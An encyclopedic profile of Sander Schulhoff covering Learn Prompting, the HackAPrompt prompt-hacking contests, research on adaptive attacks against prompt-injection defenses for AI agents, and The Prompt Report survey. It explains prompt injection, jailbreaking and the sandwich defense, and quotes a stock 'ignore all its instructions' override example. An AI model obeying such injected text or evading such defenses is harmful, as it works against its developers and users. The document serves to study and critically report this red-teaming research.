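# Sander Schulhoff: Learn Prompting, HackAPrompt and research on prompting

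## Study at the University of Maryland and the founding of Learn Prompting

Sander Schulhoff is an American AI researcher and entrepreneur who runs two linked organizations. Learn Prompting teaches people to write instructions for AI systems, and HackAPrompt holds contests in tricking those systems. He started both while studying computer science at the University of Maryland, and his two best-known papers came from this work. One analyzes the first HackAPrompt contest and won an award at a leading conference in 2023. The other surveys prompting methods.

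A *language model* is an AI system trained on a large body of text to write replies to text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, is the most familiar example. A *prompt* is the text someone gives a model to tell it what to do, and *prompt engineering* means writing and testing prompts until the model does a task well and reliably.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes an AI application follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. On the podcast How to Talk to AI in spring 2023, Schulhoff imagined a customer who is refused a refund by a shop's chatbot and then tells it to ignore all its instructions and pay the refund. *Jailbreaking* means getting a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. AI Engineer, a conference organizer, explains in its profile *Sander Schulhoff* that injection targets the developer's instructions in one application,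 while jailbreaking targets the model's broader restrictions. Schulhoff calls the two together *prompt hacking*. *AI red teaming* is attacking an AI system on purpose, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

### Diplomacy, GPT-3 and Minecraft

Schulhoff began research in his first semester, in 2020, at Maryland's Computational Linguistics and Information Processing lab, according to The Diamondback, the student newspaper. He told the Latent Space podcast, in *The Ultimate Guide to Prompting*, that he had cold-emailed about half the computer science department at random, asking to work on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. One of the few who answered was Jordan Boyd-Graber, a specialist in language processing who taught at Maryland until 2026, according to his CV. Boyd-Graber had a project on the board game Diplomacy, which Schulhoff joined.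 It was mostly about language, but a game could easily be adapted for reinforcement learning. His adviser on the project was Denis Peskov (now usually Peskoff), one of Boyd-Graber's students. An early biography preserved in upcarta's *Sander Schulhoff* names both men in those roles.

In Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and then decide whether to honor them, so a program that only calculates moves misses much of the game. The Maryland work was part of a multi-university effort to build bots that could play and talk with people. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it under the title "Stabilizing Hostilities through Arbitration and Diplomatic Engagement". On an older version of his website, Schulhoff writes that he led a team of graduate and undergraduate students on the project from spring 2022 to spring 2023, pitched four bot designs and set up automated testing. He is the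 only source for the leadership role, and he described the job more modestly to Latent Space, as mostly building infrastructure for collecting data and training models.

A translation task changed his direction. Several Diplomacy bots communicate in DAIDE, which *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of the Diplomacy-playing AI Cicero, traces to 2002 and describes as a structured syntax for creating alliances and suggesting moves. A bot confined to DAIDE needs a two-way translator to bargain with a person who writes English. The conventional way to build one is to train a model on a large number of paired sentences, but collecting them is a lot of work for a language that only game bots use. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, offered a shortcut because it could already write English and a user could explain DAIDE to it in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples. The work then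 becomes prompt engineering, which means wording a request rather than training a model.

Schulhoff told How to Talk to AI that he was "not at all an early adopter of anything GPT" and tried it only after seeing friends use it at Startup Shell, a student-run incubator on campus. He found that it translated well, wrote a short report and presented it at the lab's weekly meeting. He recalled that the professors "all seemed to like it", but gave no accuracy figure. He also wrote a software package for parsing DAIDE. When he looked for advice on writing prompts, he found little beyond a handful of posts and an early paper on chain of thought, the technique of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, according to AI Engineer's summary of his 2025 conference talk. This lack of advice partly explains why he wrote a guide himself.

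He later helped three research teams with prompting, at Maryland and at what he called "Georgetown slash Princeton". The bibliography page *Sander Schulhoff* lists a 2023 paper on using GPT to detect disagreement in the US Federal Reserve's language. The paper probably came from that work.

Schulhoff pursued reinforcement learning, his original interest, on the side. In about his second year he wanted to combine it with Minecraft and found MineRL, a software library for training agents in the game. When he asked the maintainers how to build a custom environment, they told him there was no documentation, so he read the whole code base, worked out how to do it and contributed the missing pages. He later joined the team for about a year. The team also ran an annual competition, which introduced him to running contests. The branch he worked on, BASALT, is for "fuzzy" tasks, such as building a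 house that fits in with a village, where a person can judge the result but a scoring formula is hard to write. Organizers and contestants therefore rely on human demonstrations and judgments. His publication list has two BASALT papers from 2023: a retrospective of the 2022 contest and a dataset of demonstrations and evaluations.

The same list includes a 2024 paper on Gymnasium, a standard interface between a learning algorithm and the environment it trains in. His contribution to this work is less clear. *Sander Schulhoff*, his entry in the business directory The Org, lists a past job as a software developer at the Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Gymnasium, but nothing he built there.

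He holds a bachelor's degree in computer science, almost certainly awarded in 2024. The university labels him "B.S. '24", but this is weak evidence because the label began as an expected class year. It already appears in the University of Maryland's *Mokhtarzada Hatchery Program Announces 2023-24 Student Startup Teams*, published when he was still a student. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Lead a Comprehensive Survey on Prompting Techniques* still calls him an undergraduate, and that survey came out in mid-2024. In September 2024 he told Latent Space that he was continuing with Learn Prompting "now after college", and The Org lists the degree as complete. On his old website he also said he planned to minor in science, technology, ethics and policy, but the university's articles mention only the major.

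### From class assignment to company

In the fall of 2022, an English class required Schulhoff to write a guide. He told How to Talk to AI that he chose prompting because he thought it would be more relevant than a laboratory guide on using and storing chemicals. He first considered writing a textbook but decided that was too ambitious. For the guide, he read research papers and blog posts, including those of Simon Willison and Riley Goodside, who had publicized prompt injection that September. He also drew on colleagues in his lab who had published on prompting or knew people who had. He thinks he received a grade of 95.

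The result was a free website, Learn Prompting. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Ignore Previous Instructions & Listen to This Interview*, Schulhoff compared it to a wiki page that gathers scattered sources in one place. The Diamondback reported that in early 2023 the site's lessons fell under headings such as giving proper instructions, fine-tuning prompts and hacking prompts. The lessons were all text, but the pages had embedded boxes where readers could try prompts. Schulhoff told Latent Space that he added prompt injection to the guide after seeing the original tweets about it. He expected someone to run a contest on the subject, waited a month, and organized one himself when nobody did.

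Because the guide was open source, anyone could propose changes to it. Ecosyste.ms' *learn_prompting*, an index page for the project's code, lists 1,238 changes by 137 contributors. Schulhoff's account made 680 of them, or 55 percent. Anaum Khan made 36. The Diamondback (2023) reported that Khan, a fellow student, met Schulhoff at Startup Shell and ran the organizing side of the first HackAPrompt. Luke Currier, a Northeastern University student whom the newspaper quoted as an enthusiastic reader, made 35. Zach Zhao, a 2022 Maryland graduate who also knew Schulhoff from Startup Shell, made 16. The newspaper at first named Zhao in a photo caption as the creator of the course, then corrected it. The changes range in size from a comma to a chapter, but the counts leave little doubt that Schulhoff was the main author and had a good deal of help.

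The University of Maryland's *Computer Science Major Sander Schulhoff Teams Up with OpenAI* names Fady Yanni as co-founder from December 2022, as does AI Engineer. The Diamondback's early article on the guide doesn't mention Yanni, and no account under that name is among the project's thirty most active contributors. The most likely explanation is that Yanni worked more on the business than on the text, though neither the university nor AI Engineer describes how the work was divided.

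The university also writes that the two launched Learn Prompting in December 2022 "as an e-learning platform and AI research lab". That description seems to reflect hindsight, since a couple of months later the student newspaper found a free course with a chat community, and the business took shape over the following year. In November 2023 the Mokhtarzada Hatchery, a startup program in the computer science department, chose Learn Prompting as one of its four teams. The Hatchery gives student founders workspace, mentors and up to $10,000 per team. Three alumni brothers, who sold their budgeting app Truebill for nearly $1.3 billion, fund the program and do some of the mentoring. Schulhoff said that advice from people with that sort of record had the biggest effect on the company.

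By the program's demo day in May 2024, the course had over 60 modules and translations into nine languages, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Celebrates Third Annual Mokhtarzada Hatchery Demo Day* (2024). Schulhoff said the business sold course subscriptions to individuals and was "pivoting" toward training companies' staff.

### Was it the first guide?

Biographies of Schulhoff usually say that he published the first prompt engineering guide on the internet in October 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. Harvard's National Preparedness Leadership Initiative uses almost those words, and Metacast's listing for an interview with him, *AI prompt engineering in 2025* (2025), includes a similar line. The October 2022 date is better supported than the claim that his guide was the first.

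Most sources date Learn Prompting to December 2022. The Diamondback places the assignment in that month, the university places the launch in it, and Schulhoff's current website dates the project from then. However, Ecosyste.ms records that his account created the online repository for the project's files on October 25, 2022, so he had at least started before ChatGPT was released to the public.

The project's citation file gives December 1, 2022 as the release date, one day after ChatGPT came out. Schulhoff gave the same date on How to Talk to AI when the hosts asked about the assignment. The site was public by December 16, when *Prompt Engineering Guide* (2022), a rival collection of resources, added a link to it.

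These dates would all be consistent if Learn Prompting existed as a draft in late October and launched at the start of December. Pages of the draft may have been readable online in November, which would make "before ChatGPT" loosely true. "Two months before" is wrong either way, because the repository predates ChatGPT by 36 days.

Learn Prompting was not the first guide to prompting on the internet. Within two days of starting, the rival collection listed a tutorial called "Prompt Engineering in GPT-3", whose web address bears the date May 2022, and a research survey of prompting methods that had appeared in July 2021. On How to Talk to AI, Schulhoff recalled finding random blog posts, lots of research papers and "one or two research surveys", but no condensed guide.

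In *Credits*, a page of the Learn Prompting site from August 2024, Schulhoff takes credit only for the first *open-source* guide. This claim is more interesting and easier to defend, and it may be right. His repository predates the rival collection by seven weeks, and a free beginners' course covering the whole subject does seem to have been new. The main doubt is about a Microsoft page on prompt engineering, which the rival collection also linked on December 16. Microsoft hosted the page on GitHub, the code-sharing site Schulhoff also used, and it could be older than his guide.

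### How many people used it?

| Date | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | more than 60,000 users in two months | The Diamondback |
| Spring 2023 | half a million users, 30,000 members on the chat service Discord | How to Talk to AI, with Schulhoff repeating it |
| Late 2023 | over a million users | The university's news office |
| January 2024 | about 2 million users | Schulhoff, on The Cognitive Revolution |
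| May 2024 | "millions of people" taught | Schulhoff, to the University of Maryland |
| August 2024 | more than 3 million people reached | Schulhoff, on the company's site |
| 2024 or later | over 3 million people trained | National Preparedness Leadership Initiative |

The late-2023 figure comes from the University of Maryland's *Computer Science Major Sander Schulhoff’s Paper Accepted into EMNLP 2023* (2023). Neither the newspaper nor the university explains the basis for its figure, and all the figures probably came from Schulhoff or his company. The growth is easy to believe, since the guide was free and went online just as ChatGPT gave a great many people a reason to look for one.

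The wording of Learn Prompting's claims about its audience is more doubtful than the totals. In 2023 people had "used" the site, but a year or two later it had "trained" them. The project's code includes two visitor-tracking tools, Google Analytics and PostHog, and the totals probably come from tools like these. Such tools generally count each browser on each device as a separate user, so someone who reads one lesson on a phone and another on a laptop counts twice. Someone who leaves after ten seconds still counts once. If Learn Prompting counted this way, three million is a fair measure of how many times a new visitor arrived, but a poor measure of how many people learned to write prompts.

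Smaller figures give some sense of the committed audience. In spring 2023 the Discord server had 30,000 members, 6 percent of the users claimed at the time, and by October 2024 about 4,300 people had starred, or bookmarked, the GitHub repository. Many serious readers would have done neither. The number of people who finished the course would be far more informative, but Schulhoff and the university don't give it alongside these totals.

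## The HackAPrompt competitions and the research built on them

HackAPrompt is far better documented than Learn Prompting's audience because the organizers published the prompts that contestants tried. The first contest took place in May and June 2023. Schulhoff told the University of Maryland that he ran it with the university, the Montreal research institute Mila and the AI education company Towards AI. Thirteen sponsors, including OpenAI, Hugging Face, Scale AI and Stability AI, gave money, computing credits and books.

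### The 2023 contest

Contestants attacked ten small applications, one per level. Each was a prompt with a gap, for example an instruction to translate whatever came next into Spanish. A contestant filled the gap, sent the whole prompt to a model and read the reply. On most levels the aim was to make the model write one harmless sentence exactly, with no other text, while on level 2 it was to extract a secret key. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, explain that a program can check such targets and that nobody has to produce dangerous text to win.

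For each level, contestants could choose OpenAI's GPT-3 or ChatGPT, or FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google.

The levels rose in difficulty. Level 1 was a plain translation prompt for practice. Level 5 used the *sandwich defense*, which puts the developer's instructions both before and after the user's text. Level 7 banned a list of words. Level 8's prompt explained prompt injection to the model and gave it examples of refusals. Level 9 banned five letters and put a backslash before every character the contestant typed, and level 10 allowed only emojis. Nobody solved level 10, and the organizers concede it may have no solution.

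The organizers used their judgment to give each level a difficulty *d* from 1 to 10. A successful prompt of *t* tokens (words or pieces of words) scored *d* × (10,000 − *t*), and twice that if it beat ChatGPT, the hardest target in early tests. For example, a 500-token prompt that beat ChatGPT on a level of difficulty 3 scored 2 × 3 × 9,500 = 57,000 points. The printed formula has 100,000 instead of 10,000, but the worked example and the leaderboard scores match the smaller number. The organizers reran every entry with the model's randomness set to its minimum, then added up the scores for the ten levels.

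The length penalty mattered a good deal near the top. The winning team's first answer to level 9 used more than 4,000 tokens, so it was worth at most 108,000 points under this formula. Its final answer used 227 tokens and was worth 175,914 points.

The prize pot was $37,500, but the cash prizes listed in the paper total only $16,500. Sponsors' credits probably account for most of the difference. First place paid $5,000 in cash, $7,000 in sponsors' credits and a hat. The best entry against FlanT5-XXL earned a separate $2,000.

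### What 600,000 prompts can show

Schulhoff and his co-authors count more than 2,800 participants from over 50 countries, while the university and Learn Prompting both put the number above 3,000. The prompts fall into two datasets: the 41,596 that contestants formally submitted, of which 83.2 percent worked, and the 560,161 that they tried out in the contest's online playground, of which 7.7 percent worked. A datasheet in the same paper gives somewhat larger totals for both datasets. The success rates differ mostly because people failed repeatedly in the playground and then submitted what had worked.

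The paper calls the prompts "human-written", which isn't quite accurate. The second-place team reports sending 22,000 prompts to FlanT5-XXL, some of them from a program that generated variations. If the playground recorded them all, that team produced nearly a tenth of the prompts the model received.

A contest like this can prove that a defense is beatable. The organizers had followed what they took to be best practice and thought their prompts were robust, but contestants beat nine of the ten levels within a few days. The results don't show how often real attackers succeed, because contestants could read the developer's entire prompt, experiment as often as they liked and fail without penalty, while someone attacking a bank's chatbot usually can't see its prompt and may get locked out. The 7.7 percent figure also depends on how many contestants typed random words or repeated themselves,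 as the organizers found some did.

Successful prompts can also stop working over time. Schulhoff and colleagues reran a sample of them on six models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which were not in the contest. Some prompts worked on other models, but not consistently. Those that had worked on ChatGPT during the contest did poorly when rerun on it, because OpenAI had since updated it.

From the contest and earlier research, the team cataloged 29 techniques and worked out which ones contain others. The broad groups include direct orders, disguised wording and role-play. GPT-4 then sorted 1,000 of the prompts, nearly all of which combined two or more instructions, into these categories. The finer counts are less reliable, because GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' labels only about 75 percent of the time, and the paper's text and a figure caption differ on which technique was the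 next most common.

Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that defenses that rely only on prompt wording "do not work", and that having a second model check the first one's output is not foolproof either. They compared prompt hacking to conning a person and doubted that a complete fix exists, writing that "you can patch a software bug, but perhaps not a (neural) brain." That is a broad conclusion to draw from ten prompts and three models, although the 2025 experiments described below point the same way. Their safest advice was to limit what the application can do. If a program only ever shows its users a label such as "spam" or "not spam", an attacker can't make it show anything else.

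### The award, and the claims to be first and largest

The paper won the Best Theme Paper award at EMNLP 2023, a leading conference on language processing. Schulhoff has said that it competed against 20,000 submissions, about four times the actual number. The program chairs, writing in ACL's *The 2023 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2023), count 4,909 submissions by 14,105 people, so both figures are well below 20,000. Boyd-Graber, a co-author, describes the award as "1 of 4909" on his copy of Schulhoff and colleagues' paper. The paper probably had fewer competitors still, because the award was for work on that year's theme, large language models and the future of the field, and the theme track drew a little over 200 papers. Winning it was still a considerable achievement for an undergraduate.

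Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* is subtitled "The First-Ever Prompt Hacking Competition", which is probably right if it means an organized contest with prizes. Researchers had already hired annotators to attack language models in 2022, but not as a contest. The closest rival was Gandalf, a 2023 online game from the security company Lakera in which players try to get a model to reveal a password.

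Whether HackAPrompt was the largest of its kind depends on the date and on what is counted. The paper's claim to the largest public collection of prompt injections was fair when it came out, since the biggest comparable collection it cites had 6,387 prompts. In June 2025, Learn Prompting called the 2023 contest the largest AI red teaming event ever, twice the size of the White House's, but it is unclear whether that refers to people or prompts. By number of attacks, the contest had lost the record by July 2025 at the latest, when Andy Zou and colleagues reported 1.8 million attacks from a public contest against AI agents.

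### HackAPrompt 2.0

The second edition opened in spring 2025, sponsored by OpenAI. In its announcement, Learn Prompting promised five tracks, $100,000 in prizes and targets that included AI agents and robotics systems, and called the event "the largest AI safety competition ever". The launch newsletter, Learn Prompting's *NEW*, describes two tracks. One, on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, was already open with $50,000 in prizes. The other, on agents, was due in June with $60,000. On June 12 Learn Prompting announced four harder challenges on the hazards track, a later deadline and a $65,000 prize pool.

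In 2023 the organizers had deliberately chosen a harmless target sentence, but the hazards track asked people to jailbreak models on topics where a success could cause harm. According to an unofficial copy of its homepage, HackAPrompt has released every submission to another track, called Pliny, as open data.

### The Attacker Moves Second

The most detailed results from Schulhoff's later contests are in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. Most of its 14 authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They argue that researchers test their defenses too weakly. Researchers usually use a fixed list of known attacks, but a defense can do well on that list without stopping new ones, and real attackers adapt to the defense they face. The team therefore attacked 12 defenses with methods adjusted to each one, and succeeded more than 90 percent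 of the time against most of them. The inventors of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

The study and the 2023 paper define prompt injection and jailbreaking differently, although Schulhoff is an author of both. The 2023 paper, which he updated to match definitions he published in 2024, defines injection as overriding the instructions already in a prompt, so it requires a developer's prompt. It defines jailbreaking as getting a model to do or say unintended things through prompting, which also covers most injections. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the two by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in an injection a third party works against the user.

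| Case | Test: is there a developer's prompt? | Test: who attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions | Injection | Closer to jailbreaking |
| A web page contains hidden orders for an assistant that reads it | Injection | Injection |
| A user asks a model with no developer's prompt for something its maker forbids | Jailbreaking | Jailbreaking |

The two tests give different answers for the first row, which includes every prompt in the 2023 contest because the contestants were the users. In the 2025 contest, contestants acted as the third party, writing text for an AI agent to come across while it did a job for someone else. Success rates from the two contests are therefore not comparable, even though both papers call the attacks prompt injection.

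Schulhoff, Michael Ilie of HackAPrompt and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich proposed testing the defenses against human attackers, and Schulhoff and Ilie ran the contest. Other authors built and ran the automated attacks. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 across 40 challenges. All the challenges were set in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent does tasks such as handling messages and booking travel. Contestants did not know which model they faced or whether a defense was in place.

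The team compared contestants with an automated search on 29 scenarios, each pairing a defense with a model. The search uses a language model to revise earlier attempts based on how well they did. It succeeded in 69 percent of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario.

That result describes the participants as a group. If each of 500 people had an independent 1 percent chance of beating a defense, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 percent. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, slightly more than the search did, and the other two did worse than the search. The search ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have improved its results considerably.

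Success rates per attempt were much lower. In one challenge, which put GPT-5 behind a filter from the company Protect AI, the share of successful submissions rounds to 0.0 percent. Nasr and colleagues also write that contestants beat every challenge. If so, some submissions to this one succeeded, but fewer than one in 2,000.

One of the 12 defenses was prompt sandwiching, the idea behind level 5 of the 2023 competition. In this version, the system repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Nasr and colleagues credit the defense to Schulhoff, citing an October 2024 Learn Prompting page subtitled "Strengthening AI Prompt Security". He seems to have popularized it rather than invented it, since the 2023 paper thanks Alex Volkov for it. The subtitle is oddly optimistic, because contestants had beaten a sandwich defense more than a year earlier.

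| Model | Fixed attack, with sandwiching | Automated search, with sandwiching | Automated search, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 4% | 99% | 96% |

The last model is a version of Llama with extra training against prompt injection. Sandwiching barely slowed the search on any of the four models, and human contestants got past it 178 times. If tested only against a fixed attack, sandwiching would have looked perfect on GPT-5 Mini. Its advantage was that it barely reduced Gemini's usefulness on ordinary tasks.

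Filters, the kind of guardrail Schulhoff now tells companies not to rely on, could interfere more with an agent's work. The filter PIGuard limited the search's success rate to 71 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest rate for any defense on that model, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74 to 39 percent.

The study left out systems that set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the team's attacks would nearly always have failed against them in the chosen scenarios. The results therefore don't show that every defense fails. Systems that set the plan in advance suit only some tasks, but they fit the 2023 advice to limit what an application can do.

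### Discoverability

The organizers of the 2023 contest noticed that at least 6,000 of its prompts worked only some of the time. Model output is usually partly random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, July 2025) builds a measure on this inconsistency. Schulhoff is the last of the paper's eleven authors. Four others, all at Fuel iX, part of the technology company TELUS Digital, share the main credit.

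In automated red teaming, one language model writes attacks, a second receives them and a third judges whether they worked. Researchers often try each attack once and report the average. Freenor and colleagues instead repeat every attack many times and use the share of tries that succeed to estimate the attack's *discoverability*, the chance that it works on any given try.

Suppose there are two sets of 100 attacks. In set A, every attack works half the time. In set B, 50 attacks always work and 50 never do. Both have an average success rate of 50 percent, and trying each attack once gives about 50 successes either way. Repetition separates them:

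| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack picked at random works at least once in five tries | 97% | 50% |
| Chance that an attack that has just worked also works on the next five tries | 3% | 100% |

An attacker with set B should drop any attack that fails once and keep any that succeeds. With set A, a single failure is no reason to drop an attack. Defenders who tested set A only once would label about half the attacks harmless, though these are just as dangerous as the rest. "Reliability" might have been a plainer name for the measure, which describes how dependably an attack works more than how easily someone would find it.

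Freenor and colleagues generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times, for 19,200 trials. Most attacks rarely worked, while a smaller group succeeded fairly often. The team then looked for pairs of attacks with similar wording but very different success rates, and had a model use the contrast to improve the attack writer's instructions. The new attacks succeeded more often, and the gain was larger than when the team picked pairs based on a single try of each attack.

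Even after 50 tries, the measured success rate of an attack that works half the time has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so individual attack scores are approximate. GPT-4o was also the attacker, the target and the judge. Using one model for all three may have affected the size of the improvement, but the case for repeating attacks doesn't depend on that choice.

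## The Prompt Report: a survey of prompting methods

Schulhoff's other well-known paper, *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), surveys research on prompting. The team set out to collect published techniques, give them consistent names and sort them into families. The first version, posted in June 2024, runs to nearly 80 pages.

The survey began as a fallback. Schulhoff said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Delving into The Prompt Report, with Sander Schulhoff of LearnPrompting.org* that he had been working under Philip Resnik, a Maryland professor, on a plan to measure how much more productive language models make people. After a couple of months he realized the study would take too long, and he needed something to hand in that semester. A survey seemed easier, so he allowed three or four months for it, but he told Latent Space that it took about nine.

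Schulhoff recruited people from his lab and from Startup Shell, and he emailed researchers whose papers he was reading. Four specialists in suicide prevention joined near the end for a case study. The paper lists 31 authors, and 19 of them give Maryland as an affiliation. OpenAI, Microsoft, Princeton and Stanford have one author each. Schulhoff's biography for an October 2024 conference describes the survey as done "in collaboration with OpenAI and Microsoft", which is generous given that each company had only one author, although OpenAI also gave $10,000 in credits for its models. Schulhoff told Latent Space that people from Google took part too, but no author lists Google as an affiliation.

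### Finding and screening the papers

The survey covers methods that need only ordinary text and work on many kinds of task. It leaves out those that retrain the model, and "soft" prompts, which are strings of numbers that needn't correspond to any words.

The team followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for literature reviews in which researchers record how many papers they reject at each stage. They searched for 44 keywords on the preprint server arXiv, the search engine Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, a library of language-processing papers.

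| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 4,797 |
| Duplicate titles removed | 4,247 |
| People screened 1,661 papers and rejected 316 | 3,931 |
| Papers without the word "prompt" removed | 2,352 |
| GPT-4 screened 1,071 papers and rejected 787 | 1,565 |

*The Prompt Report* gives a total of 4,797 records, but its counts for the three databases add up to 6,403. The later subtractions are all correct, so one of the database counts is probably wrong and the final set is unaffected.

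Two people independently screened 300 of the papers and agreed on 92 percent of them. The team then wrote a prompt for GPT-4 to do the screening and tested it on 100 papers that people had already labeled. GPT-4 accepted 75 percent of the papers that belonged (its *recall*), and 89 percent of the papers it accepted did belong (its *precision*).

GPT-4 therefore missed about a quarter of the relevant papers it reviewed. Going by the table's figures, it accepted 284 papers, 18 percent of the final set. If it performed as it had in the test, about 250 of those were relevant, and it wrongly rejected about 80 others. That loss is tolerable in a survey of this size, since an important technique usually appears in more than one paper.

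Schulhoff told Latent Space that the procedure let the team say that "for the most part, we didn't miss anything important". That claim is fair for the collection of papers, but the survey's structure depended more on his own judgment. He started by making sections for the techniques he wanted to include, and he chose the main topics himself, in a way he called "somewhat arbitrary" on The Cognitive Revolution. A later statistical analysis of the papers' topics produced much the same list.

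### A vocabulary and six families

*The Prompt Report* defines 33 terms and covers 58 prompting techniques for text and 40 for other media such as images and video. In their conclusion, Schulhoff and colleagues mention more than 200 techniques without explaining the difference. *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024), which appeared four months earlier, covers 29.

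The field needed a vocabulary. The paper that introduced GPT-3 gave the example "Translate English to French: llama" and used the word *prompt* only for "llama". The survey's definition covers the whole text, which is how most people now use the word.

The 58 text techniques fall into six families, according to how they tackle a problem. This prompt combines two of them:

> A baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 20. How many are left? 3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 20 = 16. The answer is 16.
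>
> Four buses have 30 seats each, and 95 pupils get on. How many seats are empty?

This is *few-shot prompting*, which means putting examples of the task in the prompt, because the baker's question comes with its answer. It is also *chain of thought*, the best-known kind of *thought generation*, because the answer includes the working. A user can get the working without an example by deleting the baker's question and answer and adding "Let's think step by step" to the question about the buses.

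In *decomposition*, the model first lists the smaller problems (how many seats are there, and how many are taken?) and then solves each one. Decomposition overlaps heavily with thought generation. Schulhoff told Latent Space that he sometimes found that someone had merged the two sections in the draft, and that he was still working on how to explain the difference.

*Ensembling* means combining several answers into one. In *self-consistency*, for example, a user runs the same prompt several times with some randomness and takes the most common answer. If five runs give 25, 25, 35, 25 and 25, the answer is 25. The remaining families are self-criticism, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer, and zero-shot prompting, a catch-all for other techniques that use no examples.

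The most practical advice is about how to choose examples. Earlier research had found that just reordering them could raise accuracy from below 50 percent to above 90 percent on some tasks. In interviews, Schulhoff has put the low end at zero. He recommends a random order, a balanced mix of labels, a common format such as "Q" and "A", and examples that resemble the case at hand. More examples usually help, though the gains may shrink after about 20. Some researchers found that mislabeled examples did little harm, while others found a sizable effect. The team took this advice from other people's papers and didn't test it separately.

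### Six setups, one model

The survey includes two experiments of its own. The first compared six setups on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, using 2,800 questions and one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team ran most setups in six variations of wording and layout. For self-consistency, they generated three answers per question.

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 62.7% |
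| Step-by-step instruction | 54.7% |
| Step-by-step instruction, majority of three | 57.4% |
| Examples | 65.2% |
| Examples with working | 69.2% |
| Examples with working, majority of three | 69.1% |

The Decoder's *Massive prompt report uncovers the weird world of prompting large language models* concluded that prompts with examples are the most effective. Such prompts did score highest on this test, but examples that showed no reasoning gained only 2.5 points over the bare question, and sampling error alone is nearly 2 points either way.

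Oddly, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 8 points, and Schulhoff and colleagues don't explain why. The scoring method may have contributed. A program counted an answer as correct only if it matched certain patterns, such as a single capital letter in parentheses, and a model that writes out its reasoning has more ways to miss them. Examples with worked reasoning would show the model how to end its answer, which may be part of why that setup did so well.

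Self-consistency did not improve the best setup. If the model's errors had been random from run to run, a majority vote over three runs would have raised accuracy from 69 percent to about 77, so the model probably repeated the same mistakes.

When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked how far the findings would carry over to other models, Schulhoff said he hated the question because it was a good one and he couldn't answer it well. Running all the models he wanted would have taken about a month. He thought the advice on examples would hold up.

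### Twenty hours against an optimizer

In the second experiment, Schulhoff spent about 20 hours refining one prompt by hand. The task was to detect *entrapment*, the feeling of being unable to escape an unbearable situation, which is an important warning sign of suicidal crisis. Two trained coders had labeled 221 posts from a peer-support forum on Reddit. Schulhoff worked with 121 of them, and the team kept the other 100 for testing.

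The score was F1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both precision and recall are high.

The first model kept giving mental health advice instead of a label, so Schulhoff switched to another version of GPT-4. A plain prompt with a description of entrapment then caught every relevant post but also flagged three irrelevant posts for each relevant one, for an F1 of 0.40. Adding ten labeled examples raised the F1 to 0.45.

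His best prompt used a method he devised along the way, Automatic Directed Chain of Thought. He asked the model to label a post. If the label was right, he asked why. If it was wrong, he gave the correct label and asked the model to explain that one. The post, the explanation and the correct label then became an example in the prompt. Ten such examples raised F1 to 0.53, with precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.86. (Schulhoff and colleagues swap these two figures in one passage.)

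Part of that score depended on a professor's email about the project, which Schulhoff had included in the prompt and accidentally pasted in twice. Removing the second copy lowered F1 to 0.45, and removing both lowered it to 0.39. Even replacing the names in the email lowered it to 0.45. Rerunning an identical prompt could shift F1 by 0.04, so the drops were larger than the usual noise, but nobody could explain them.

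His more serious mistake was telling the model to count only explicit statements of feeling trapped, which he did because it flagged too many posts. Clinical experts found that people can express entrapment indirectly, so the instruction was wrong, but it stayed in his best prompt. The team also concedes that F1 was probably a poor target, because missing someone at risk is worse than a false alarm. They advise keeping domain experts involved throughout.

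The team then tried DSPy, a software framework that automatically tests sets of examples and keeps the prompt that scores best. Its best prompt reached an F1 of 0.548 on the 100 test posts, with precision of 0.385 and recall of 0.952. These scores fit only one set of counts, in which 21 posts showed entrapment and the prompt caught 20 of them but wrongly flagged 32 others. Flagging every post would have given an F1 of 0.35.

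The scores of 0.53 and 0.548 come from different posts, so they can't be compared directly. On the test posts, DSPy did "much better" than Schulhoff's prompts. He had compared 18 versions on the same 121 posts, and the version that scores best in such a comparison tends to do less well on new posts. DSPy tuned its prompt on those posts too, so this is at most part of the explanation. DSPy also ran on a different version of GPT-4, so the prompts may not account for the whole gap.

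Schulhoff told Latent Space that "DSPy beat me in 10 minutes" and that this changed his mind about automation. He pointed out that tools like DSPy need correct answers to score against, which makes them hard to use for open-ended writing. The comparison involved one engineer and 221 posts, so it shows that software can beat an experienced person on a real task, but not how often it would.

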